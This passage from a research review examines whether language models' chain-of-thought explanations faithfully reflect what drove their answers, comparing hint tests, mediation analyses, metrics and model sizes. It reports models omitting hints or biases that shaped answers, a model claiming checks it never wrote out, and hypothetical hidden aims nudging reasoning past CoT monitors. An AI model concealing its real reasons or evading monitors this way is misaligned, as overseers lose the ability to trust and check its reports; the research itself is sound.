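The direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. The metadata is absent from the prompt in the 0.45 case, so the CoT text must have carried the metadata's influence. The two effects add up to 0.55, but the metadata and the new CoT together raise the probability by 0.80, because each increases the other's effect. The ratio 0.35/0.55, or 64%, is therefore not a valid measure of how much of the influence passed through the CoT.

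With professor hints, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata hints, while the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares. New CoTs also worked by making the other options less likely. The exception was Qwen3-32B with metadata hints, where the new CoTs made the hinted answer less likely and so can't have carried the influence.

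A weakness of these results is that the new CoT ends by stating the hinted answer in all four examples that Zaman and Srivastava print. A model given the sentence "the correct answer is (D)" will probably choose D regardless of the reasoning before it. The indirect effect could therefore be large even if the model's answer was fixed before the CoT began and the reasoning had no effect on it.

An experiment by Macar and colleagues largely avoids this problem. They gave exam questions to a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, each with a professor's hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 questions where the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they took one CoT that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They put its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times, then repeated this with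 the first two sentences, and so on.

The hinted answer usually became more common gradually from sentence to sentence, and the early sentences already pushed the model towards it. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted CoTs.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model might not mention a hint even if it doesn't intend to deceive. Writing out an intermediate result or a relevant fact helps a model answer, but restating a hint about what a professor thinks usually doesn't. The hint can still make sentences that favour the professor's answer slightly more likely, and many such nudges add up.

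### What a reader could learn from it

The indirect effect measures how the text affects the model, not what a reader can learn from it. A reader who knows about circuits could see that "unobstructed" is a bad reason to answer "open", but could not learn from the CoT that metadata had prompted that answer.

Other models don't reliably detect even the bad reasoning. In informal tests, Bogdan and colleagues asked models to find the flaw in hinted CoTs. Weaker models consistently found nothing wrong, and stronger ones often agreed with the flawed logic, although they could easily answer the same questions on their own. A simple word-count classifier distinguished hinted from unhinted CoTs with 65% to 75% accuracy, so the text contains traces of the hint, but a reader can't identify the hint from word counts.

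The same thing can happen with a factor that the law forbids. Bogdan and colleagues found that a job candidate's apparent ethnicity and gender affected how often a model wrote that the candidate was too senior for the role. Such statements influenced the decision. A rejected candidate who read the CoT would learn a reason that affected the decision, but not that the model would have given it less often for a candidate of a different apparent ethnicity or gender.

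The "open" CoT meets Zaman and Srivastava's own standard of detail for the original prompt, because an observer could reproduce the model's prediction from it. But an observer who believed the CoT would also expect the model to predict "open" with the metadata deleted, and would probably be wrong.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* tests this kind of prediction on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) was −0.083 for Qwen3.5-9B and −0.190 for Gemma 4 12B. Only Gemma's score is clearly below zero, but neither model's explanations helped with prediction.

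The researchers' remedy is to delete from the question whatever the explanation doesn't cite as an influence, then ask again. This raised the scores to 0.211 and 0.125, with confidence intervals that start at zero. The remedy changes the answer to fit the explanation rather than making the explanation more complete, so it is useful mainly when the omitted factor should not have influenced the answer.

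### Sampling until the hint appears

If a model omits the hint because it has to compress, Zaman and Srivastava reason, then it should mention the hint in some of its attempts. They sampled 128 CoTs for each question. If *n* of these led to the hinted answer and *c* of those acknowledged the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen CoTs acknowledges it is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

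where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With professor hints, this score came close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B at 16 samples and stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. With the other two hints, more samples made little difference to the small models.

The score rises with *k* even if mentions are random. If a model mentions the hint in 10% of its CoTs, the probability of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. But a user who reads only one CoT has a 90% chance of not seeing the hint mentioned. The experiment also gives the model more attempts without increasing the length allowed for each. Chen and colleagues had found that CoTs that omitted a hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so it is doubtful that tight length limits explain the omissions.

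Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every type of hint, with differences only in the starting rate. They take the sharp rise for professor hints and the nearly flat scores for the others as evidence that the type of hint determines whether a model can give a faithful explanation at all. But differences in the starting rate can produce this pattern by themselves. These are Gemma's rates in the original hint test on easy science questions, with the score that random mentions would give:

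| Hint | CoTs that acknowledged it | Expected score at 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 246 of 1,427 (17%) | 95% |
| Metadata | 10 of 2,282 (0.4%) | 7% |

They also suggest that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging. This is hard to reconcile with Young's finding that models acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving rule-breaking.

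The judge model adds further doubt. Zaman and Srivastava compared its verdicts with their own labels for 100 CoTs and report a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. These figures imply that they found 16 acknowledgements and the judge found 14, with only 5 in common. The judge agreed with them on 80 of the 100 CoTs, but a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed on 84. GPT-4o wrongly accepted far fewer CoTs, but still missed 12 of the 16 acknowledgements.

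The missed acknowledgements don't seem to have affected the filler and unlearning results much. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated those tests using only CoTs with no hint-related words, the overall trends were the same.

False acceptances matter more for faithful@*k*, because a single one makes a whole set of samples count as a success. The judge wrongly accepted 9 of the 84 CoTs without an acknowledgement, or 11%. At that rate, a model that never acknowledged the hint would still score about 84% at 16 samples. The low metadata scores show that the judge doesn't make this mistake equally often for every hint, but its errors could account for much of the rise with professor hints.

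Whether a CoT "omits" a hint depends on whether mentioning the hint is enough or the CoT must give it as a reason. Zaman and Srivastava left Qwen3-32B out of one mediation analysis because all its CoTs contained words related to the professor hint. But the judge had counted 55 of that model's 84 switches on the same questions as unfaithful. Unless the judge was wrong, those CoTs mentioned the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason.

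### Whether the omissions are dangerous

Barez and colleagues concede that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that "any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains a dangerous risk". They are concerned about how people use CoTs. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers that used CoT, they estimate that 217 relied on it to reflect the model's computation, either in their methods or in a safety argument. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so. A doctor who reads a single CoT can't tell whether it leaves out the deciding factor.

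This is a good reason not to rely on an unchecked CoT, but it doesn't answer Zaman and Srivastava's main objection because it assumes that an omission counts as unfaithfulness. It also gives no threshold for "notable", and an omission rate that is tolerable in a homework assistant may be unacceptable in a hospital.

Barez and colleagues go further in their table of failures, saying that a CoT with an undisclosed bias describes a decision process "that is not the operative one". The mediation experiments are evidence against this as a general rule, since the reasoning in many such CoTs did help lead the model to its answer. Barez and colleagues' completeness requirement, which covers only the critical causes, is easier to defend.

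METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) summarises experiments on a different risk, that a model might use information without a monitor noticing. Models were given clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed a CoT to use the clue, the CoT almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect this.

This is compatible with high failure rates on hint tests, because a model can adopt a professor's opinion without working anything out. METR concludes that monitoring is more reliable for more complex reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues similarly argue that long secret plans are difficult, because a model with a hidden aim can only nudge its CoT towards steps whose usefulness it recognises without writing anything down. They add that a model could still, for example, act as a government adviser and slightly favour conflict in each of many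 recommendations.

METR's finding therefore supports using CoTs to detect elaborate misbehaviour, but not relying on them to reveal a simple bias. CoTs will also become less useful for detecting elaborate misbehaviour if models learn to use more complicated clues without writing out their reasoning, and Anthropic has already reported that its newer models are better at such unwritten reasoning.

### Which part is about the word

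Experiments can settle whether the CoT influenced the answer, how often it acknowledges the hint, and whether a reader can use it to predict the model's behavior. The findings on these points are compatible. CoTs that omit a hint often still transmit some of the hint's influence on the answer, but readers seldom learn of that influence.

The rest of the dispute is about what to call such a CoT, and no further experiment could settle it. Suppose everyone accepts the invented probabilities for the electrical example and agrees that no reader could have guessed the role of the metadata. Zaman and Srivastava could still call the CoT incomplete but not unfaithful. Barez and colleagues would call it unfaithful because it is incomplete, and *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* lists incompleteness as one of two kinds of unfaithfulness. Under the definition in *Faithfulness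 as Information Flow*, the CoT could count as complete without naming the metadata.

The size of the hint's effect can help in choosing between the two descriptions. If the metadata only tipped a close decision, the stated reasons may account for most of the answer, and "incomplete" is a fair description. If the model would almost never have answered "open" without the metadata, a CoT that omits it leaves out the main reason, and calling it merely incomplete would mislead anyone who relied on that description.

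## Reading results that conflict

Two tests can give opposite results for the same explanation. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) had four models write post-hoc explanations for questions from six datasets, then scored the explanations with two published metrics. The metrics disagreed on 50.4% of the explanations.

### Why two metrics disagreed half the time

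The composite metric is the average of three scores:

- The model writes questions based on the explanation. The score is the share that it then says the explanation can answer.
- The model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer. The score is 1 if the model's own answer then changes and 0 if it doesn't.
- The tester removes the words that the model considers most important. The score depends on how often the model recognises that it no longer has enough information.

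An explanation counts as faithful if its average is at or above the 75th percentile for that model and dataset.

The edit metric has no such cutoff. The model changes the explanation as little as possible to support a different answer, then answers the question again with the edited explanation in the prompt. If it switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

These are the results for three of the datasets, averaged over the four models:

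| Dataset | Explanations per model | Disagreement | Faithful only on the composite metric | Faithful only on the edit metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA (five-option common-sense questions) | 310 | 48.3% | 104 | 46 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 250 | 51.7% | 119 | 10 |
| Causal Judgment (what caused an event in a story) | 190 | 53.4% | 32 | 70 |

The composite metric was more lenient on the first two datasets, and the edit metric on the third. Dhaini and colleagues say that the direction is consistent across models within each dataset, but in their own counts for logic puzzles it differs between models. For Llama 70B, 130 explanations passed only the composite metric and 19 passed only the edit metric, whereas for GPT-4o-mini the counts were 28 and 90.

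So much disagreement is surprising, because a third of the composite metric is nearly the same test as the edit metric. The cutoff is probably part of the cause. A top-quarter cutoff should accept about 25% of explanations, but on GSM8K the composite metric accepted at least 119 of 250 (48%), which can only happen if many explanations tie at the cutoff score. A metric that accepted half of all explanations at random would disagree with any other metric about half the time, so the measured disagreement is close to what two unrelated metrics could produce.

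Dhaini and colleagues used faithfulness scores to choose which explained examples to include in a prompt. Compared with choosing at random, choosing by the composite metric lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 5.7 percentage points, and choosing by the edit metric lowered it by 40.5 points.

Parcalabescu and Frank compared more tests, running seven earlier ones alongside CC-SHAP on 11 models and five tasks. These are the shares of cases that six of the tests counted as faithful for two of the models on the sentence-pair task:

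| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 65% | 58% |
| Planted hint | 1% | 100% |
| Early answering | 53% | 0% |
| Filler | 57% | 0% |
| Adding mistakes | 58% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | 47% | 100% |

GPT-2 hardly ever changes its answer, whatever the tester does to the prompt or the CoT. It therefore scores 100% on tests that reward a stable answer and 0% on tests that reward a changed one, so these scores are not evidence of whether its explanations are faithful.

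Other models show a milder version of this effect. Early answering gives a model a higher score when its answer changes, while paraphrasing gives it a higher score when its answer stays the same. For ten of the 11 models, the two scores on this task add up to between 89% and 105%. Both tests therefore seem to measure mainly how easily a model changes its answer when someone disturbs its CoT.

### Do larger models explain themselves more faithfully?

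Four studies that asked this question reached different conclusions.

| Study | Definition | Tasks | Models | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues, 2025 | Completeness, tested with inserted words | Common-sense questions and sentence pairs | 75 models from 13 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | Scores rise with size within each family |
| Parcalabescu and Frank | Several, including causal dependence | Five language and reasoning tasks, 100 examples each | Models with 7, 13 and 40 billion parameters | No trend |
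| *Walk the Talk?* | Completeness, tested with whole concepts | Social bias and medical questions | Three commercial models whose sizes are not public | The oldest and weakest model scores highest |
| Mayne and colleagues | Simulatability | Records from tables, and moral dilemmas | 18 models from five families | Scores rise among small models, with no clear trend among commercial ones |

The sharpest contradiction is between Siegel and colleagues and *Walk the Talk?*, and a difference in definition can't explain it, because both studies measure how well the factors an explanation mentions match the factors that affected the answer. The studies differ in their tasks, their models and the size of the factors they change.

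On the question about the two men at the bake sale, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o explained their answers in almost the same way, always citing what the men were doing and almost never their wealth. But GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 for faithfulness and GPT-4o scored −0.34. What the men were doing had a large effect on GPT-3.5's answer (0.37) and hardly any on GPT-4o's (0.03).

Safety training may have caused that change in behaviour, in which case the lower score has little to do with size. Comparing three models that differ in size, age, training and developer can't separate the effects of these differences, especially with such wide credible intervals.

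Mayne and colleagues partly agree with Siegel and colleagues. In the Qwen 3 family, NSG rose with each increase in size across the six models. Scores in the Gemma 3 family also tended to rise with size. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly and that size stops mattering past a modest level of capability. Siegel and colleagues found no such limit. The two studies used different definitions and tasks, so their results can't show which difference explains the disagreement.

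Parcalabescu and Frank say they could neither detect nor exclude a relation with model size. Their study was not well suited to finding one, because they tested only LLaMA 2 and Falcon in more than one size.

Studies of causal dependence also conflict. Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended less on the CoT in their largest model than in a smaller one, whereas *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more. It also describes a 2024 replication of Lanham and colleagues' work in three model families. After the replication corrected for models' preferences for particular answer options, small models looked much less unfaithful. But the corrected score also tracked accuracy closely (*R*² = 0.74), so it may have measured capability.

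A fixed set of questions is also easier for a larger model. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal states while it was still writing its CoT. On the same exam questions, the classifiers were more accurate at the start of the CoT for larger models. Smaller models had a smaller gap between what the classifiers could predict from the internal states and what a reader could learn from the CoT. The smaller models may look more faithful only because their internal states don't yet contain the answer.

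Explanations are not necessarily less accurate when answers depend less on them. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without a CoT when they already had a strong belief about the answer. Unfaithfulness itself was more common when their beliefs were weak.

The best-supported conclusion is that very small models are worse than larger ones at explaining which factors influenced them. Beyond that, a model's size does not reliably predict whether its explanations are faithful.

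### Four checks for diagnosing a conflict

Someone faced with two conflicting results can ask four questions, in this order:

1. Did both tests judge the same explanations?
2. Did they score the same unit, such as a step, an explanation or a model?
3. Did they use the same threshold for calling something faithful?
4. Did they use the same definition?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the tester should remove that difference and compare the results again. The conflict is about the definition of faithfulness only if it remains when all three answers are yes.

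LLaMA 2 7B scored 65% for inserted words and 1% for planted hints, but these scores fail the first check because the model wrote post-hoc explanations for one test and CoTs for the other. Explanations of the same kind can also vary between runs. When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated their tests three times on one task, the models wrote different explanations each time, so the scores from the earlier tests varied considerably.

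The tests must also include the same cases. In the earlier example, a hint changed 40 of 100 answers and the model acknowledged it in 10 of those 40. Young's method counts only the changed answers, so it gives 25%. Parcalabescu and Frank also count the 60 unchanged answers as faithful, so their method would give 70%.

Scores can also differ greatly depending on whether a test examines single steps or whole CoTs. If 100 CoTs have ten steps each, and only three steps in each affect the answer, a test of single steps gives a score of 30%. If removing the whole CoT always changes the answer, a test of whole CoTs gives 100%. Both scores are correct, because the first is a percentage of steps and the second is a percentage of CoTs.

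The two metrics that Dhaini and colleagues compared pass the first two checks but fail the third. A fairer comparison would set the cutoff so that both metrics accept roughly the same number of explanations. If they still disagreed on half of the explanations, the cutoff could not be the reason. For a hint test, the equivalent is using one judge model and one rule for every CoT, since scores in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* varied with the classifier.

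In one comparison by Siegel and colleagues, the conflict remains after the first three checks. They scored the same explanations with the test that counts only omissions, with the correlation, and with a simplified correlation that uses only whether the answer changed. The simplified correlation accounted for 92% of the variation in the full one, so replacing the size of the shift with a yes-or-no threshold made little difference. The omission test accounted for only 9%. The main remaining difference is that only the correlations penalise an explanation for citing things that didn't matter. The conflict is therefore about whether a faithful explanation must leave those things out, as well as include what did matter.

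Dhaini and colleagues advise treating disagreement between metrics as measurement uncertainty, which is sensible when the cause of the disagreement is unknown. But when two tests measure different properties, both results can be accurate, and averaging them would hide which property the explanation lacks.

### Contradictory answers and unacknowledged shortcuts

Sometimes a model's own answers conflict. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions that can't have the same answer. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, and then the reverse.

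The model correctly answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It also answered no to the reverse question in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. Someone who read only one of these CoTs might find nothing wrong with it.

Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair of questions if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general preference for yes or no on that type of question. Of 4,834 pairs, they flagged 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini and two (0.04%) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. They tried 20 combinations of thresholds, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

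A low rate of contradictory pairs can have causes other than faithfulness, because a model can't contradict itself when it declines to answer. With the short budget, Claude failed to give a clear answer at least once in ten attempts on 27.1% of the questions. With a much longer budget, that share fell to 6.5% and the rate of contradictory pairs rose slightly.

The flagged pairs could also have more than one cause. Reversing a question might change which facts the model recalls, and its CoT could then report those facts accurately. In 52% of a typical model's flagged pairs, the facts changed but the argument didn't. In another 18%, the model changed its argument but not its facts, which a difference in recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the preference for yes or no in the models' internal states before the reasoning began.

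The same researchers looked for shortcuts in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which *n* there are positive integers that satisfy 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found a solution for *n* = 1 and tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any larger *n*. The final answer is right, but the CoT contains no such examination. When the researchers showed this step to the same model in a separate conversation, it called the step invalid.

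The problem with this CoT is that Claude claimed to have done work that the CoT doesn't contain. Claude may have remembered the answer, guessed it, or worked it out without writing anything down. A bad argument alone doesn't make the CoT unfaithful, since a model that guesses can report its guess accurately.

Barez and colleagues classify such leaps as latent shortcuts, which they say only methods that look inside the model can detect. But Arcuschin and colleagues found such leaps by having a judge model assess the written steps and then checking the judge's findings by hand. Looking inside the model is necessary only when the written argument is coherent, as in Claude's account of adding 36 and 59.

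### What common patterns usually mean

The table gives the most likely interpretation of each pattern, once the tester has ruled out differences in explanations, units and thresholds. The names in brackets are the three failure modes that Barez and colleagues describe.

| Pattern | Likeliest reading | What a user can still conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on the text, but the text omits a factor that mattered | The factor worked at least partly through the text, as the postcode did in the loan example | The stated steps helped to produce the answer, but something else may have shaped them |
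| The text names the right factors, but removing it changes nothing | The model didn't need to write the text | The reasons may be accurate, but the model could act on them without writing them down |
| The explanation is predictive, but the mechanism differs | It describes the pattern of answers and not how the model computes them | Forecasts for similar inputs are reasonable, but not forecasts of where the computation will fail |
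| The explanation names the right factors, but observers predict no better with it | It doesn't say how the factors combine, or observers could already predict the answers | The named factors are worth testing |
| A bias changes the answer and the text doesn't mention it (bias-driven rationalisation) | The model argued for an answer that the bias favoured | The argument can be checked on its merits, but it isn't a full account of the decision |
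| A step is wrong, but the answer is right (silent error correction) | The model used a correct value that it didn't write down | The answer may be usable, but the written method isn't |
| The text is coherent, but the model's internals show another route (latent shortcut) | The text leaves out or misdescribes part of the computation | The text is useful where other evidence confirms it |
| The model gives the same answer to opposite questions | It prefers yes or no, or it recalled different facts | One of the answers is wrong, and neither CoT is reliable without a check |
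| A correct answer rests on an unacknowledged leap | The answer came from memory, a guess or unwritten work | The answer may be right, but the text doesn't prove it |
| The answer never changes, whatever the tester does | The model is insensitive to the edits, or the edits are too weak | Nothing about the explanation |

When a result has more than one possible reading, another experiment can often help. If removing single steps changes nothing, the tester can remove several steps that repeat each other, or make the model unlearn a fact that the text states. If a model gives the same answer to opposite questions, the tester can compare the facts in the two CoTs. If the facts match and only the argument changes, a difference in recall did not cause the inconsistency.

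## Checking whether the tests detect unfaithful explanations

Two tests can also disagree because one of them doesn't work. Researchers have no ready supply of explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful, so they build cases where they know the correct result from how they made them, then check whether the test produces it. Sun points out that these known results are specific to particular tasks and constructions. They also depend on a definition of faithfulness, so a test can fail the check simply because it measures something else.

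### One answer for two reasons

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, an earlier paper by Zaman and Srivastava, uses edited models. Suppose a researcher edits one copy of a model so that it gives Berlin as the capital of France, and another copy so that it gives London. Both copies should answer no to "Is Paris the capital of France?", but for different reasons. For the first copy, "because Berlin is the capital of France" is a faithful explanation and "because London is the capital of France" is not, so a good test should score the Berlin explanation higher.

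Causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs that a test ranks correctly:

*D* = (pairs in which *F*(faithful explanation) > *F*(unfaithful explanation)) / (all pairs)

*F* is the test's score. The test scores both explanations in a pair on the same edited model. Choosing between them at random would give 0.50.

In the main experiments, the "edit" was a new fact in the prompt, with an instruction to use it, and the models' weights stayed the same. The explanations came from the researchers' own templates and a helper model, because the edited models often failed to mention the edited fact. There were four tasks:

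- Fact-checking, as in the Paris example.
- Analogy: the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". In one version, it can rely on both cities being capitals. In the other, one country has a different capital, so the model can rely only on each city being in its country.
- Object counting: the model counts the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". The answer is two, even after an edit that makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture.
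- Multi-step reasoning: the model says whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. Genghis Khan has seven children in one version and eleven in the other, both more than Caesar's three.

Each cell gives the score for Qwen 2.5 7B, then for Gemma 2 9B.

| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits (inserted words) | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
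| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP, CoT | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
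| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that no test exceeded 0.50 across all models and tasks. But paraphrasing scored above 0.50 in all eight combinations of model and task, though significantly so in only five. No test scored significantly above 0.50 on multi-step reasoning, but that task had only 200 questions, compared with 1,000 each for analogy and object counting. With 200 questions, a test whose true score was 0.55 would reach significance little more than a third of the time.

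### Why a tie counts as a failure

The formula counts a success only when the faithful explanation scores higher, so a tie counts as a failure. This matters most for tests that return only yes or no. Suppose such a test gives both explanations the same result in 90 of 100 pairs, scores the faithful one higher in 8 and scores the unfaithful one higher in 2. The formula gives it 0.08, although it ranked 8 of the 10 untied pairs correctly. Counting each tie as half a success would give 0.53.

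The coin-toss baseline of 0.50 is also too high for these tests. A test that labels explanations faithful at random with probability *p* labels only the right one faithful in *p*(1 − *p*) of pairs, which is at most 0.25.

For the two tests with scores near zero, the experiment's design produces the ties. The counterfactual-edit test fails an explanation only if an inserted word changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention the word. The researchers prepared both explanations without reference to that word, so both pass when the answer stays the same and both fail when it changes. These scores are therefore no evidence about explanations that a model writes after the insertion. Measuring the shift in probability wouldn't help, because the inserted word has the same effect on the answer whichever explanation the tester is scoring.

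The simulatability test measures whether an explanation helps a second model predict the original answer. The Berlin and London explanations both imply "no", so they help equally. A different question, such as "Is Berlin the capital of France?", would distinguish them, because only the Berlin explanation would lead an observer to expect a yes. The low scores therefore don't count against measures such as NSG, which test predictions on other inputs.

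Ties also complicate the paper's case for continuous scoring. For Qwen, Zaman and Srivastava compared yes-or-no versions of four tests with versions that use the change in the answer's probability. The continuous version scored higher every time, and the filler test's score on fact-checking rose from 0.01 to 0.82. But two probabilities are rarely identical, so continuous scoring removes most ties whether or not it ranks explanations better. On object counting, the filler test's score rose from 0.05 to 0.43, which is still worse than random guessing. To compare the versions fairly, we would also need to know how often the yes-or-no version ranked the wrong explanation higher.

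### Whether the edits worked

The "right" verdict is correct only if the model uses the new fact. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the two explanations, assuming that the faithful one should be more probable. It nearly always was in fact-checking, but in the analogy task it was more probable in fewer than half of the pairs, perhaps because the edits contradict well-known facts about capitals. CC-SHAP's 0.94 for Gemma on that task, the highest score in the table, may therefore reflect agreement with wrong labels. The check is also indirect, since a model can assign a sentence high probability without using it to answer.

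Some of the best scores depended on the set-up. When the researchers changed Qwen's weights instead of its prompt, the filler score on fact-checking fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and with explanations written by the model it was 0.48. The paper reports a correlation of 0.91 between the fact-checking scores under the two editing methods, but that figure depends on the two tests that score near zero under both methods. For the other six scores in the table, it is −0.37.

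Both models in the main experiments are small. The researchers also ran four of the tests on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and found no uniform trend with size. On object counting, the paraphrasing test's score rose from 0.74 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest, while the filler test's score fell from 0.33 to 0.08. Unless most pairs tied, a score of 0.08 means that the filler test usually scored the unfaithful explanation higher. A likely reason is that the edited fact is already in the prompt. Replacing an explanation that repeats this fact with dots changes little, while replacing one that contradicts it removes a conflict. The filler test gives higher scores for large changes and the paraphrasing test for small ones, so they rank the same pair in opposite orders.

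The construction treats an explanation as faithful if it states the fact behind the answer. This definition is closest to completeness and leaves open whether the text produced the answer. The early answering and filler tests measure causal dependence, and the Berlin and London sentences might push a model towards "no" equally strongly. A low score is a good reason not to use these tests to show that an explanation gives the model's real reason, but weaker evidence that they fail to measure dependence.

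### Models trained on known steps

Researchers have more control over a model they train themselves. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. (The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so 18 − 19 gives 96.) The correct middle step is always known, but a model could calculate the answer either from that step or directly from the first expression, and both routes would produce the same perfect chains.

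To tell them apart, the researchers replaced the first number in the middle step with a random one. If the step becomes 30 − 19, a model that uses it answers 11, while a model that skips it still answers 96. Models used the step when few middle steps in the training data contained errors. Above a threshold, which depended on how many first expressions contained errors, they increasingly skipped it. With errors in 1% of first expressions and 10% of middle steps, a single model used the step at first but skipped it by the end.

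In between, the model's answers became almost random whenever the step contradicted the first expression. A test that counts any changed answer as dependence would pass this model, although the model was following neither the step nor the expression. Checking for the specific answer that the altered step implies would avoid this mistake.

The study explains how unfaithfulness arises but doesn't evaluate existing tests. Its models could be used to evaluate them, but the study determines which route a model takes by altering a step, which already assumes the causal-dependence definition of faithfulness. Using this method to check the adding-mistakes test would mean comparing two similar tests. The study's other definition compares the whole chain with the correct one, so it would classify the triangle CoT as unfaithful even though that CoT accurately reported its own miscalculation.

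### Verdicts from people and from hints

For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), two experts labelled CoTs as faithful or unfaithful and marked the steps responsible. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) compared several tests against these labels. They report AUROC, the probability that a test rates a random unfaithful CoT as more suspicious than a random faithful one. Ties count as half, so chance is 0.50 even for a yes-or-no test.

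| Signal | All answers | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Knowing that the answer is wrong | 0.70 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Step removal | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Step removal scores a CoT by how much the answer's probability changes, on average, when the tester deletes one step. It did worse than chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has genuinely solved a problem can still work out the answer without the deleted step, so its CoT gets a low score. The accurate explanation of why ice floats fails the early answering test for the same reason.

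The labels are also questionable. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) shares Jacovi and Goldberg's doubts about human judges of faithfulness, and these experts had to rely on how the text read. A judge model reads the same text, which may be why it agreed with them best. The experts probably also knew which answers were wrong, and 69% of the CoTs they called unfaithful ended in a wrong answer. So step removal's 0.35 shows that it disagrees with careful readers, but not whether the test or the readers are right. Until July 2026, the benchmark's documentation also reversed the codes for correct and incorrect answers, so anyone relying on it would have swapped the last two columns.

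Angdembay and colleagues also built cases without annotators. They took problems that a model had got wrong, added a hint to the right answer, and called the CoT unfaithful if the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. Step removal again scored below chance (0.39 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.25 for Qwen 2.5 7B). The unfaithful label assumes completeness, as did the hint test that *Faithfulness as Information Flow* used to rank two models. The label is also unreliable because many of the switches may have been due to chance. A single new attempt without the hint solved 59% of the problems.

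In a third construction, the researchers gave seven models an answer and told them to justify it. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states could recognise the resulting CoTs in every model. But classifiers of this kind did not do significantly better than chance on the expert-labelled CoTs from two of the models. The clearest artificial cases may therefore be a poor substitute for the unfaithfulness that tests need to detect in practice.

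### Changes that should make no difference

Some checks don't require knowing whether any single explanation is faithful. A tester can make a change that shouldn't affect the test's result and see whether it does. Sun cites evidence that the unlearning test can fail this kind of check, because making a model unlearn irrelevant or shuffled content also changes the score substantially.

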